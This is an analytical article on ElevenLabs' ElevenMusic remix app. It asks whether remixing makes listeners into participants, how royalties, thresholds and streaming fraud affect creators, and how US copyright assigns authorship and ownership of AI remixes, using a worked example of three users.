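A techno version of a song could keep the words and tune but replace every sound, or it could keep the separated vocal as well as the words and tune. Only the second version uses the sound recording, but the two might be hard to tell apart in the app. A listener can hear whether the words and tune are still there, but may not be able to tell the singer's actual performance from a good imitation.

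The difference matters most for songs like those on *Eleven Album Vol. 2*, where real people sang. If a model generated the entire source track, there was no singer, and keeping the vocal means reusing audio that the same model may have produced earlier for someone else.

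## Does remixing turn listeners into participants?

ElevenLabs promises to turn "passive listeners into active participants" and says artists will benefit too. In its relaunch announcement, it wrote that fans would reshape and share music, while artists would get "continuous feedback loops", a wider reach and an audience of collaborators. Competitors make similar promises. Suno tells creators that publishing a song brings listeners, feedback and remixes that take their sound "somewhere you never expected".

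Three people supported the pitch, and each had a stake in the product. Kevin Jonas Sr., the founder and chairman of Jonas Group Entertainment, said the app turned a song into "something people can step into, not just listen to". He added that artists should keep their ownership and rights. Amy Stroup of Danger Twins said the app mirrored how musicians work, since an artist can start with a lyric, hear it take shape and "invite others in on the process". Derek Cournoyer wanted to give fans "a more active way to experience the music they love".

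Cournoyer works for ElevenLabs, Stroup appears on *Eleven Album Vol. 2*, and Jonas manages Stroup, as Music Business Worldwide noted. All three made their statements at the relaunch, so they were mostly describing what they hoped would happen.

The pitch rests on four claims that ElevenLabs could check with its own data and a survey of its users:

- A large share of listeners make remixes.
- Remixes bring people back to the source track.
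- People who remix feel like authors.
- The original creators welcome the results.

ElevenLabs has published no figures on any of these. Its count of 4,000 artists can't show how many listeners remix, and neither can the 14 million generated tracks that Music Business Worldwide reported before the app came out.

The company's description of the app has also moved away from listeners. In April, the company called listening "the starting point", but by November White was describing an app "built around you as the songwriter", for musicians, hobbyists and anyone with an idea for a song. The new wording may only have been meant to distinguish the app from ElevenCreative, but it describes people who come to the app wanting to make something.

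### How many listeners remix

The best-documented comparison is Scratch, a website where people, mostly aged 8 to 17, share animations and games they build from blocks of code. Any user can download a project, change it and share the new version, and the site encourages this. But *Computers Can't Give Credit* (Monroy-Hernández, Hill and colleagues, 2011) reported that only about 28 percent of account holders had ever uploaded a project. The share among all visitors must have been lower, because people could browse without an account.

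*The Remixing Dilemma*, by Hill and Monroy-Hernández, tracked 536,245 projects from a single year, each for a year after its release. Other users remixed only 7 percent of them. The average project received 13.6 views and 0.15 remixes, or about one remix for every 90 views. A few projects attracted far more attention, including one with 658 remixes. Hill and Monroy-Hernández advocate remixing but concede that much-remixed works that lead to highly original remixes may be rare.

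At the same rate, a song on ElevenMusic with 1,000 plays would have about 11 remixes. The real number could be higher, because a Scratch user has to open someone else's code and work out how to change it, while an ElevenMusic user types a few keywords. It could also be lower, because Scratch attracts people who want to build things, and many people open a music app only to listen.

Audiomack, a streaming service with 50 million monthly users, is closer to ElevenMusic in the effort it requires. Its Audiomod feature lets listeners change a song's speed and pitch or choose a preset effect. Audiomack (2026) announced that 30 million people had used it since February 2024, producing more than 260 million plays of modified tracks. That is about nine plays per person. The 30 million accumulated over two years, so it can't be read as a share of the 50 million monthly users. Still, many listeners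 will use a simple control when it comes with songs they already know.

A much higher figure comes from Suno, where 90 percent of daily users make something, according to Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman*. (Sequoia, a venture capital firm, led ElevenLabs' $500 million funding round in February 2026.) But people who open a song generator every day probably do so to make songs. The figure also includes songs made from scratch, so it is weak evidence that listeners become remixers.

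Surveys suggest that many people would like to alter songs. The consulting firm MIDiA Research surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in early 2026, and its *Gen AI music and audio modification Data snapshot* (2026) reports that more than half were interested in some form of audio modification. In *The state of music AI*, Cirisano and Kahlert concluded from a 2024 MIDiA survey that people were more interested in modifying their favourite songs than in generating new ones, but warned that not everyone who can remix will want to. In another report, MIDiA described turning interested people into users as "an evident challenge".

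Most tracks on ElevenMusic are by little-known creators, so few listeners will find a favourite song there to alter. Adding famous songs might not solve this problem. The music data company Luminate found that people were least comfortable with AI when it made new music in the sound or style of existing artists, and that acceptance of this use had fallen most among young people. Discussing the findings in NPR's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), Schomer predicted "a potential uphill battle" for streaming services that plan AI remix tools. The two sets of surveys are compatible, since someone may enjoy speeding up a song and still dislike an AI imitation of the singer.

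### Whether a remix leads back to its source

A remix extends an artist's reach only if some listeners go on to the source track or at least notice whose song it was. In 2007, halfway through the period that Monroy-Hernández and colleagues studied, Scratch began crediting the original creator under every remix, with a link to the original project. A 10-year-old user liked the link because it saved searching, but a teenage user had noticed that many people did not look at the credit and "confused the remix with the original". The study did not measure how many people followed the link.

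The promised feedback depends on artists hearing the remixes of their songs. Of 2,543 remixes shared on Scratch during the study, the original creators had looked at only 932, or 37 percent, and commented on 388, or about 15 percent of all the remixes. Scratch was only a few months old, and creators would probably see more remixes on a site that alerted them to each new one.

Remixes can also draw attention away from the source. Hill and Monroy-Hernández found that the odds of a remix being remixed again were 2.2 times those of an otherwise similar original project. If the same happened on ElevenMusic, the techno version of a soul ballad might attract most of the later remixes, and the people making them might never play the ballad. The app also blocks downloads of such remixes, so new listeners would mostly have to find them in the app.

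Deezer, a streaming service with its own remix feature, links each altered version to the original recording and counts its streams towards the original. iMusician, a music distributor, quoted Deezer as saying that users had modified 30 percent of the tracks shared on TikTok. This suggests that altered songs have a large audience, but the figure does not measure how many listeners later look up the original, or how many people alter songs, because thousands of users may share one person's sped-up version.

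### How original creators react

Every Scratch project carries a licence that allows other people to reuse it, but many creators still objected when someone did. An earlier analysis of the site, which Monroy-Hernández and colleagues cite, found that about a fifth of the creators who saw a remix of their project left a positive comment, and about the same proportion accused the remixer of plagiarism. One 13-year-old complained that another user had changed the background of his game and called it "her creation".

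The site's administrators hoped that automatic credit would reduce such complaints. Monroy-Hernández and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in creators' reactions before and after the change (p = 0.27). Credit that remixers wrote themselves was much more strongly associated with positive reactions, as the table shows. Neutral comments make up the remainder.

| Original creator's reaction | Remixer wrote no credit | Remixer wrote a credit |
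|---|---|---|
| Positive comment | 16% | 31% |
| Negative comment | 16% | 14% |
| No comment | 62% | 49% |

The researchers called these results tentative. The credits may not have caused the whole difference, because a child who writes a thank-you note may also make a friendlier or better remix. But interviews with 12 young people supported the researchers' explanation that a credit matters because someone took the trouble to write it. A nine-year-old dismissed the automatic line because "it always says that". A 10-year-old preferred a written note because the remixer could "say 'thank you' and things like that".

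ElevenMusic could easily apply this finding by giving remixers a space for a note to the original creator. Its creators may react differently from the children on Scratch. Unlike the children, they can earn money from streams and might see a popular remix as competition. But someone who made a song by typing a sentence may care less about changes to it than a child who spent a week building a game.

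Experienced songwriters can be very sensitive to changes in their work. *MultiVerse* (2026) describes how artists responded when AI adapted their lyrics to different contexts and listeners. One said that songwriters "choose every word very carefully", so changing a single word made the song feel slightly wrong. Another felt the result was "very quickly becoming not my song". A third compared the adapted lyrics to "Monet-inspired" AI art and argued that the songwriter deserved credit and payment even if the new version belonged to someone else.

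A techno remix that keeps the lyrics would avoid the complaint about words, but a singer might have the same complaint about a new voice. The artists in *MultiVerse* were also judging changes to their own songs in a research project, whereas on ElevenMusic a stranger decides what to change and the artist may find out only afterwards.

### Whether remixers feel like authors

Someone who requests an AI remix may not feel that they made it, regardless of how copyright law treats it. Research with musicians suggests that this feeling depends heavily on effort. *Supporting Creative Ownership through Deep Learning-Based Music Variation* (2025) describes musicians who used Rhapsody Refiner, a tool that relies on its users' own creativity. They often felt the finished song was theirs and pointed to the work they had put into shaping it. One would "genuinely feel bad" about passing off AI work as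 their own. The paper recommends that tools meant to support a sense of ownership require effort from the user.

People who put considerable effort into making music with AI may still doubt how much of the result is their own. *I made this (sort of)* (2025) is a composer's account of working with Suno and Udio. For one piece, the composer had Suno set the text of Ernst Toch's *Geographical Fugue*, selected 22 audio files from the results and composed new music from them. That is far more work than choosing a genre, yet the composer kept looking for ways of "reinserting" a personal voice into the generators' polished output.

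Not everyone ties authorship to effort. An AI engineer in *MultiVerse* claimed full ownership of adapted lyrics, arguing that AI was only a tool. Another participant suggested that lyrics become "audience-authored" when a system adapts them using information about the listener. On that view, listeners could co-author a song without deciding anything.

Prompts give a rough idea of how much effort people put in. In *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music*, Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues (2025) collected 101,953 songs from the public pages of Suno and Udio, dating from May to October 2024. About 41,000 of the songs had prompts, with a median length of around 80 characters. The earlier example of a remix request, "techno, driving, dark, female vocals", is less than half as long. Some users entered identical prompts, and an outside service seems to have written some prompts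 automatically.

Short prompts do not prove that users did little. Only about a quarter of the Suno songs came with a description of this kind, probably because many users had filled in the lyrics and style themselves. Some may have spent an hour on the words, while others pasted in text from a chatbot.

A person who remixes a song by changing its genre will therefore probably feel less like its author than a musician who has shaped a track for hours. But a listener who has never written a song may still be proud of a techno version that took two minutes, because they can't compare it with what they would have made alone, as the musicians could. None of these studies tested such listeners.

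### Whether choosing a genre is enough

One objection to ElevenLabs' pitch is that picking a genre is a very limited form of participation. The user chooses the genre, and the model generates everything else, from the drum pattern to the length of the chorus. On Scratch, the amount of change gave some idea of how much work the remixer had done. An 11-year-old user told Monroy-Hernández and colleagues that a remix with "a bunch of differences" was good and one with only two was bad. A genre remix would easily pass this test because every sound may be different, even though the user has typed only one word.

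Hill and Monroy-Hernández concluded that a site designed to encourage more remixing may get more superficial work. They measured originality by counting how many blocks of code someone would have to change to turn the original project into the remix. Remixes of original projects differed by 41 blocks on average, and remixes of remixes by 24, though the researchers doubted that this gap mattered much in practice. Remixes of well-known creators' projects differed by 32 blocks, compared with 44 for unknown creators' projects. The numbers could look different with AI, because a complete change of sound takes no more work than a small one, but a catalogue full of one-word remixes would raise the same concern.

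The reply to this objection is that newcomers can join in because remixing takes little effort. MIDiA Research's *Answering questions from MIDiA's "The State of AI and Music" webinar* notes that young creators in the Global South often start with generative AI and mobile apps because these are easier to take up than established music tools. Someone who would never open professional production software might try a remix, enjoy it and become curious about how songs work.

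Scratch offers some support for this. *Remixing as a Pathway to Computational Thinking* (Dasgupta, Hale and colleagues, 2016) analysed more than 2.4 million projects by over a million users. Those who remixed more also used a wider range of programming commands, even after accounting for how many projects each had made. This is a correlation, so keen learners may simply remix more. Scratch users can also see the code of the project they are changing and learn how its author solved a problem, whereas an ElevenMusic user who asks for a techno version receives a finished track and cannot see the chords or arrangement behind it.

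Users can learn more from Composer because they can hear what changing one section does. ElevenLabs could count how many people who start by changing a song's genre later edit a verse or write their own lyrics. If many do, the case for easy remixing would be much stronger.

Some listeners may want to make only small changes to a song, and those changes may still matter to them. MIDiA Research's *Is Audiomod the future of streaming, or just the beginning?* argues that labels misunderstand fans when they release ready-made sped-up and slowed-down versions of a song, because fans also want to make the changes themselves. A person who turns a ballad into techno for a run has taken a more active part than someone who skips to the next track. But if that person never publishes the remix, the artist gets no feedback or new listeners from it.

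## Who is paid when a remix is streamed

A remixer on ElevenMusic can earn money when other people stream the remix. It is unclear whether the creator of the source track gets any of it, because ElevenLabs did not explain this in its relaunch announcement or its music terms. The rules are probably in the Creator Royalty Terms, which ElevenLabs mentioned in a footnote to the announcement. There it said that earnings depend on "listener engagement, eligibility thresholds, and platform revenue". Web searches do not find the Creator Royalty Terms, though users may be able to read them in the app.

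The footnote doesn't define "listener engagement", which could mean streams, minutes of listening, likes or remixes. It also doesn't give the percentage of "platform revenue" that goes to creators. That revenue presumably comes mostly from Pro subscriptions. If ElevenLabs paid out half of it, a monthly pool of $100,000 would require about 20,000 subscribers at $9.99 each, before any commission for Apple. After the relaunch, PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Opened a Music Store While Taylor Swift Lawyered Up* reported that the company had not disclosed the payout structure.

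### The reported conditions

The most specific figures come from AI Musicpreneur, a website and newsletter about making music with AI. It lists three conditions for earning:

- a Pro subscription
- 11,000 lifetime streams on the platform
- 50 followers

Creators who meet all three conditions receive payments based on a share of total platform streams. The site has a commercial relationship with the company. The AI Musicpreneur's newsletter edition *You can now earn from AI music legally* gave the same conditions, but ElevenMusic sponsored it, and its author disclosed that ElevenLabs was a partner. A partner may well have the correct numbers but also has a reason to present them favourably. The newsletter came out at the relaunch, so ElevenLabs may have changed the conditions since.

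AI Musicpreneur also calls the payments "per-stream", which could suggest a fixed price for each play. A pro-rata pool fits the company's footnote better, because platform revenue changes from month to month. Spotify also pays rightsholders by their share of streams, and says Premium subscribers add more to its pool than free listeners do.

ElevenLabs has been more open about how it pays authors on ElevenReader, its app for listening to books and other texts. According to ElevenLabs' *Who is eligible to receive ElevenReader payouts?*, an author earns $1.10 for every user who listens to at least 11 minutes of their work. Authors can therefore calculate their earnings from their own listener count, with 300 such listeners earning them $330. A musician on ElevenMusic would also need to know the size of the pool and how many streams everyone else had. The repeated use of 11 suggests that ElevenLabs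 chose the 11,000-stream threshold partly because of its name, and not only to limit fraud.

At the relaunch, ElevenLabs said it was extending "a similar model to music," referring to the model its voice library uses. The voice library paid out $11 million, but it is a different product, so that figure is a poor guide to what a song will earn.

### Whether a source track earns from its remixes

ElevenLabs came closest to promising payment for remixes in June, when it wrote that users could publish their work and "earn when others listen to or remix it". This could mean that a creator is paid each time someone makes a remix, or receives a share of what the remix earns. It could also mean only that remixes count as engagement when the company calculates the creator's own share. The creator of a song with 50 remixes, one of them a hit, would earn very different amounts under these readings.

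The person who presented ElevenMusic on Product Hunt, a site where people discuss new products, assumed that remixes would count towards the engagement figures that creators' earnings are based on. They still asked how the royalty split worked and whether the original artist would "get a cut automatically", but nobody had answered on the page.

The music terms that ElevenLabs issued in October 2026 do not settle the question either, because they contain no clause on creator royalties or on a split between a source track and its remix. They cover the company's music service in general and do not mention ElevenMusic, so the app's own rules could include a split. Until ElevenLabs makes those rules easier to find, people deciding whether to publish a song cannot tell whether they would earn anything from a popular remix of it.

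Other companies have explained how they share money from reused music. YouTube's *Share revenue using Creator Music* gives the example of a video with two songs whose owners share its revenue and one that the video's maker has licensed. The maker receives a third of the usual 55 percent, or 18.33 percent, minus 2 percentage points for additional music rights, which leaves 16.33 percent. Constantin's *Deezer launches a remix tool that does not use AI* (2026) reports that Deezer pays royalties on every stream of remixes of commercially released songs. Artists who opt in to Spotify's planned AI tool will also earn royalties, according to Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026).

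### What a split would be worth

As an invented example, suppose ElevenMusic has $100,000 to divide in a month when users stream tracks 50 million times. Each stream is worth $0.002, so a remix with 200,000 streams earns $400. Without a split, the remixer keeps all of it. If the remixer and the creator of the source track share it equally, each gets $200.

The source creator's total also depends on where the remix's streams come from. Suppose the source track is a soul ballad that would have had 300,000 streams and earned $600 without the remix. The remix's 200,000 streams might all come from unrelated tracks, in which case the ballad would still have 300,000, or they might all come from the ballad, which would then fall to 100,000. The table assumes that both creators qualify for payment and that the platform's total stays at 50 million streams.

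| | Source creator, no split | Source creator, equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Ballad keeps its 300,000 streams | $600 | $800 |
| Ballad loses 200,000 streams to the remix | $200 | $400 |

So if the remix takes all its plays from the ballad, even an equal split leaves the ballad's creator $200 worse off than before. The general rule is:

change in the source creator's earnings = v · R · (s − d)

Here v is the value of one stream, R is the number of streams the remix receives, s is the source creator's share of the remix's earnings, and d is the fraction of the remix's plays that would otherwise have gone to the source track. The source creator gains when s is larger than d. With an equal split, s is 0.5, so the creator gains if less than half of the remix's plays would otherwise have gone to the source track.

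With no split, s is zero, and the creator can gain only if the remix sends people back to the source track. If it brought the ballad 40,000 extra plays, the creator would earn another $80. ElevenLabs has the listening data to measure this effect. The value of d is probably different for a techno version than for one that changes only the tempo, because someone looking for workout music may never have wanted the ballad, while a slightly faster ballad competes for the same listeners.

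An equal split becomes more complicated when someone remixes a remix. If a lullaby made from the techno version earns $400, ElevenLabs could divide the money equally among all three creators, giving each $133.33. Or the lullaby's creator could keep $200 and pass $200 to the techno remixer, who would keep $100 and pass $100 to the writer of the ballad. After ten remixes, equal shares would give each of the 11 creators about $36. Repeated halving would still give the newest remixer $200, but the writer of the ballad would receive only about 39 cents.

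### What happens below the threshold

The remix's earnings also depend on how ElevenLabs treats streams of creators who do not qualify. Suppose those streams make up 20 million of the 50 million. If ElevenLabs counts them in the total but pays nothing for them, the remix still earns $400, and $40,000 of the pool is not paid out. If it instead divides the whole pool among the remaining 30 million streams, the remix earns about $667. Taken literally, AI Musicpreneur's phrase "total platform streams" suggests the first method, but the site may not have meant it so precisely.

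For a small creator, the subscription may be a bigger obstacle than the stream count. At $0.002 a stream, the 11,000 streams needed to qualify are worth $22, and it is unclear whether ElevenLabs pays for them once the creator qualifies. A creator with 1,000 streams a month would take 11 months to qualify and would then earn $2 a month, while Pro costs $9.99. They would need about 5,000 streams a month to cover the subscription, or 4,000 on the annual plan. Someone who already pays for Pro to make more songs has no extra expense, but someone who subscribes only to collect royalties could pay more than they earn.

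The conditions could also keep a split from reaching the creators who most need it. Suppose the ballad's writer is on the free plan and has 12 followers and 500 streams, while the techno version has 200,000 streams. An equal split would give the writer half of the remix's $400, but the writer meets none of the reported conditions. ElevenLabs could solve this by counting a remix's streams towards the source creator's 11,000, or by exempting the source creator's share from the threshold. Without such a rule, a split would mainly help creators who already had an audience.

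### Mass uploads and fake streams

A pro-rata pool pays according to plays, and AI makes it cheap to produce tracks that might attract them. A Pro subscriber can generate 400 tracks a month. A remixer can also start from a song that listeners already like. The newsletter describes each remix as "a new publishable asset". If remixers keep all the money, they have a reason to make many versions of the most popular songs, and those songs' creators have a reason to resent them. Splitting the money with those creators would weaken both reasons.

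Fake streams, usually played by software or paid accounts, take money directly from other creators. If someone added 5 million fake plays to the example, the total would rise to 55 million. The fraudster would collect about $9,091, and the techno remix would earn $364 instead of $400, even with the same number of listeners.

Deezer's figures show how large this problem can become. The service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days, according to its October announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). AI tracks first passed half of daily uploads that summer (Belfiore, *Deezer*, 2026). AI tracks attract only 1 to 3 percent of streams, and in 2025 up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent. If that rate still held, genuine plays of AI tracks would be as little as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams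 on Deezer.

Deezer excludes the fake streams it detects from its royalty calculations. In July it also began removing AI tracks that people had promoted with fake streams or that nobody had played for at least six months, as PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reported. The company sells its technology for detecting AI music, so it benefits if other services worry about fraud.

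Some of the audience is real. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57 percent already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. A threshold of one track is easy to meet, and many of these people probably did not know they had one, since 74 percent of streaming users in the survey thought their playlists contained none.

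ElevenMusic may have less fraud than these figures suggest, since it limits how many tracks each account can generate and, according to AI Musicpreneur, pays only Pro subscribers. Someone running 100 Pro accounts on the monthly plan would spend $999 a month and need about 500,000 streams to recover it at the rate in the example above. But ElevenLabs says its own model underlies every track in the app, so it cannot copy Deezer's practice of singling out AI tracks for closer attention and has to look for fraud in listening patterns instead.

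### Whether thresholds help

Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility* argues that a payment threshold discourages people from delivering "hundreds or thousands of recordings, earning small amounts on each". Spotify also requires a minimum number of different listeners, which it keeps secret, so that a handful of users cannot qualify a track by playing it hundreds of times. AI Musicpreneur makes a similar argument for ElevenMusic's conditions, saying they filter out "spam, not effort".

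Spotify requires more than 1,000 streams before paying royalties, according to TuneCore's *Streaming Royalty Payouts, Explained*. Deezer requires the same number of streams and also 500 different listeners. Apple Music and Tidal have no such threshold.

ElevenMusic's reported minimum is 11 times as high as Spotify's, but it apparently applies to a creator's total lifetime streams, so an account that has reached it can't fall back below it. Spotify applies its minimum to each track separately, and a track that loses popularity can become ineligible again.

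This makes the threshold weak against the scheme Spotify describes. Someone who published 400 tracks a month would have 1,200 after three months, and could reach 11,000 streams with about nine plays of each. None of those tracks would qualify on Spotify. On ElevenMusic, the account would then earn from every track, including new ones, if it had Pro and 50 followers. The follower requirement is a rough substitute for counting different listeners, but a fraudster could meet it by creating 50 free accounts.

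The payment threshold mostly hurts honest newcomers. A singer with 300 regular listeners and 9,000 streams earns nothing, even though she has added to the catalogue that draws people to the app and others may have made successful remixes of her songs. A higher threshold would exclude more singers like her, while fraudsters could just buy more plays. Discarding fake streams, as Deezer does, is fairer to small creators when detection works, but it will miss some fraud and may occasionally penalise a real burst of popularity.

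ElevenLabs could combine a lower threshold with a minimum number of different listeners for each track. It could also hold a newcomer's earnings until the account qualified, then pay the full amount. That would leave time to check for fraud without denying newcomers with real audiences the earnings from their first 11,000 streams.

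## Who is the author of an AI remix, and who owns it

Under American law, an AI remix has an author only for the parts that a person created. One track can contain one user's melody, another user's verse and an accompaniment that belongs to nobody. Authors own the copyright in their parts at first and can later sell or license it, so the first step in determining who owns a remix is to identify who created each part.

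Suppose Ana writes lyrics and a melody. She uploads a recording of the tune played on her piano, pastes in the words and has the AI perform the song as a soul ballad. Ben turns the ballad into drum and bass with a one-line prompt. Chloe remixes Ben's version and adds a verse, writing the words and tune herself. Listeners can still recognise Ana's song in both remixes. No court appears to have ruled on a remix chain like this, so lawyers have to reason from older rules and a few recent cases about AI images.

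### Why American copyright needs a human author

The clearest of those cases began in 2019, when the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture generated by an AI system called the Creativity Machine. According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert denied, but one thing is cert-ain*, Thaler listed the machine as the sole author and himself only as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and two courts upheld the refusal. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

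The Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which left the earlier rulings in place without endorsing their reasoning. The case leaves most ElevenMusic users' questions open. Thaler had said that the machine worked alone, so the courts did not have to decide how much a person must contribute.

In a 1991 case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that copyright requires only a slight amount of creativity, but that hard work alone does not count. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) applies these principles to generative AI and concludes that people can claim their own material if it remains perceptible in the output, as well as their creative arrangement or modification of what a model produced. It also concludes that prompts alone were not enough with the tools available in January 2025. Courts do not have to follow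 the Office, but it decides what to register, and American owners generally need a registration before they can sue.

### Ana: a human song in a machine's recording

Ana is the author of the composition. Handing the words and melody to an AI performer does not take her copyright away.

To make *Rose Enigma*, the artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses by hand and used an AI system to turn the drawing into a realistic image. The U.S. Copyright Office registered Kashtanova's drawing as it appeared in the result, because the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems were still visible. The registration did not cover the realistic lips or the lighting, which the system had added. In another case, an applicant gave an AI system a photograph and asked for the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused registration because the photograph was no longer clearly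 visible in the output.

Under the equivalent test, Ana has a claim to her words and tune in the ballad if people can hear them there. If the model has turned her tune into a different one, she still owns the tune she played on the piano but has no claim to the new melody. In either case, she does not own the bass line and string parts the model added.

The ballad's sound recording probably has no owner. The author of a recording is normally a performer or producer, but here a model generated the voice and instruments, and Ana's request for a soul ballad was only an instruction. She would have a stronger claim if her piano playing were still audible. The Copyright Office registered a recording by the country singer Randy Travis that was made with AI because a stroke had limited his speech. James Dupré sang the song, and a model made the vocal sound like Travis while keeping Dupré's phrasing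 and timing. If Ana sang the ballad herself and used AI only to change the tone of her voice, the recording could qualify in the same way.

To register the song, she would have to disclose the AI-generated parts if they were more than trivial. She could then claim the lyrics and melody and exclude the rest from her claim. The Office has registered hundreds of works containing AI material on this basis.

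### Ben: one line of instructions

Ben's prompt probably gives him no copyright in the drum and bass version. The U.S. Copyright Office treats a prompt as an instruction that conveys an idea, and copyright protects only the way someone expresses an idea. The Office compares prompting to hiring an artist. In a dispute over a commissioned sculpture, an appeals court held that an organisation did not become a joint author by proposing the work and giving detailed suggestions. Universal Music Group similarly argued to the Office that nobody becomes a song's author by asking a friend who plays music for "a pretty love song".

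The Office also tested prompting itself by asking Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, along with a long list of photographic terms. Gemini left out some of what the Office requested and added other details, such as a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat. It concluded that the system, not the user, had determined most of the expression.

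Under the Office's reasoning, rejecting nine versions before choosing the tenth does not make Ben the author. The Office calls this "re-rolling" the dice, because each attempt gives the user more outputs to choose from but no more control over any of them. The law professor Daniel Gervais compared it to looking in a gallery for a painting of an elephant at sunset, since finding exactly the right painting does not make someone its painter.

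Some specialists think the Office has gone too far. Barry Sookman's *Understanding the copyrightability of AI* (2025) criticises its conclusion about prompts as too broadly stated. American law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a person whose detailed instructions carry an original conception into the output should count as its author. In 2023, a Beijing court similarly protected an image whose maker had selected more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the result.

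An American court may soon address the question in *Allen v. Perlmutter*. Jason Allen won an art prize at a state fair with an image he made in the AI generator Midjourney. He used about 600 prompts, according to the title of Brooks (2026), *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*. The U.S. Copyright Office refused registration because Allen would not exclude the AI-generated parts from his claim. Allen compares Midjourney to a camera, while the Office argues that he is claiming expression that Midjourney created, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. In the Office's *US reply brief and cross motion for summary judgment* (2026), government lawyers wrote that Allen had only "modestly revised" the machine's image in Photoshop and other software.

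The case was still pending in Colorado on May 28, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and no ruling appears to have followed. A victory for Allen would help people who write long, specific prompts and revise the results, but it might do little for Ben, who wrote a one-line prompt. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes a separate legal fight over Tung Tung Sahur, an internet character that its maker created with seven prompts, a much shorter process than Allen's.

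Ben could strengthen his claim by doing more of the work himself. Midjourney lets users regenerate only a selected part of an image, and the Office accepts that people can use such tools to control individual creative elements. ElevenMusic's section-by-section editor, Composer, is similar. If Ben rearranged the song, cut the second verse and built a new ending from several takes, he might own that arrangement, though not the sounds in it. Doubling a chorus would probably not be enough, since the Office generally refuses to register a selection of only two or three elements.

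### Whether Ben needs Ana's permission

Ben needs Ana's permission because his remix contains her words and tune, and this is true even though he has no copyright of his own. Within ElevenMusic, the permission presumably comes from the terms Ana accepted when she published the ballad. She could object if he used the remix outside the app.

Ben could try to treat the remix as a cover. The compulsory licence for covers in section 115 of the Copyright Act allows a performer to adapt the arrangement of a published song to suit their own style, as long as they don't change its basic melody or fundamental character. A drum and bass version that keeps Ana's tune might meet that condition, even at twice the speed, but one that replaces her chorus would not.

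Under the same section, such an arrangement has no copyright unless the songwriter expressly agrees. A human drummer who spent a month arranging Ana's ballad under a compulsory licence would therefore have no copyright in the arrangement either, but would have one in the recorded performance.

A streaming service usually obtains the licence and pays the royalties into a shared pool. The Copyright Office has said that songs without a human author are not eligible for the licence. Ana's song would be eligible, but a song whose words and music both came from a model would not.

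If the remix kept only the ballad's mood, Ben would not need Ana's permission under copyright law, because nobody can own sadness or a slow tempo. No fixed percentage or number of notes determines when a remix infringes. *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), written by two lawyers, explains that AI output may infringe when it follows a song's melodies, structure or cadence so closely that the two are substantially similar.

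### Whether a regenerated recording copies the original

Copyright in a sound recording is narrower than copyright in a composition. Under section 114(b), the owner can stop people from reusing the recorded sounds, even in rearranged or altered form, but not from independently recording an imitation, however close. A band that recreates every note and studio effect of a famous record needs a licence for the composition but not for the recording.

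An AI remix may fall on either side of this rule, depending on how the system made it.

| How the system makes the remix | Copies the composition? | Copies the source recording? |
|---|---|---|
| It gives the model the lyrics and the pitches of the tune, and the model generates all the sound | Yes | No |
| It keeps the original vocal and generates a new accompaniment | Yes | Yes |
| It adds noise to an encoded copy of the track, and the model removes the noise | Yes, if the words or tune survive | Unsettled |
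| It gives the model only a description of the style | Usually no | No |

It is unsettled whether a remix copies the source recording if the model regenerates the sound. A remixer could argue that the model generated every sound afresh, so the result is an imitation. The recording's owner could reply that an MP3 player also rebuilds sound from compressed data, and nobody doubts that an MP3 is a copy. The owner's argument is stronger when the system adds little noise, because much of the output's information then comes from the source recording. With heavy noise, the remix may share only a rough outline with its source. A court would need to know how the system worked, which ElevenLabs has not published.

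A system also copies the source track to process it. That copy could infringe the recording copyright even if the finished remix contained none of the original sound, unless ElevenLabs had permission or a legal defence such as fair use.

This may not matter for Ana's ballad in the United States. If no human performed or produced the recording, it has no copyright, and Ben can reuse its sounds freely as long as he has permission for the words and tune. The distinction matters much more for a track with a real singer, such as those on *Eleven Album Vol. 2*. A singer might also object to an imitation of her voice, but she would have to rely on laws other than copyright, such as state laws against the commercial use of a person's identity.

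### Chloe: a new verse on somebody else's song

Chloe owns the verse she wrote. Section 103 of the Copyright Act limits copyright in a derivative work to what the new author added, so she gains no rights in Ana's melody by building on it. Ana gains no rights in the verse either. They are not joint authors of the song, because joint authors must intend from the start to combine their contributions, and Ana finished hers before Chloe became involved.

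Chloe would need Ana's permission to release the remix outside the app, since the remix still contains Ana's words and tune. She would not need Ben's permission if he contributed only a prompt. Ana would need Chloe's permission to perform the new verse at a concert, even though Ana wrote the rest of the song.

If Chloe never had permission to use Ana's song, her verse may lack copyright protection too. Section 103 denies protection to any part of a work that uses existing material unlawfully. A separate verse with its own tune might still be protected, but new words set to Ana's melody probably would not be. Courts have sometimes been stricter. In *Anderson v. Stallone* (1989), a federal court in California refused protection to everything in a writer's unauthorised outline for a *Rocky* film, including the parts the writer had invented.

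Chloe's claim also depends on having written the verse herself. If ElevenMusic had generated it for her, the verse would have no author, just like Ben's drums. Other users couldn't hear the difference, so keeping her drafts would help her show that she wrote it.

The derivative work rules assume that the earlier work had an author. If Ana had typed one sentence and let the model write the whole ballad, the ballad would have no copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that a modified version of a purely AI-generated output does not technically qualify as a derivative work. Copyright law would then not require Ben and Chloe to ask Ana before using the ballad, and Chloe would still own her verse.

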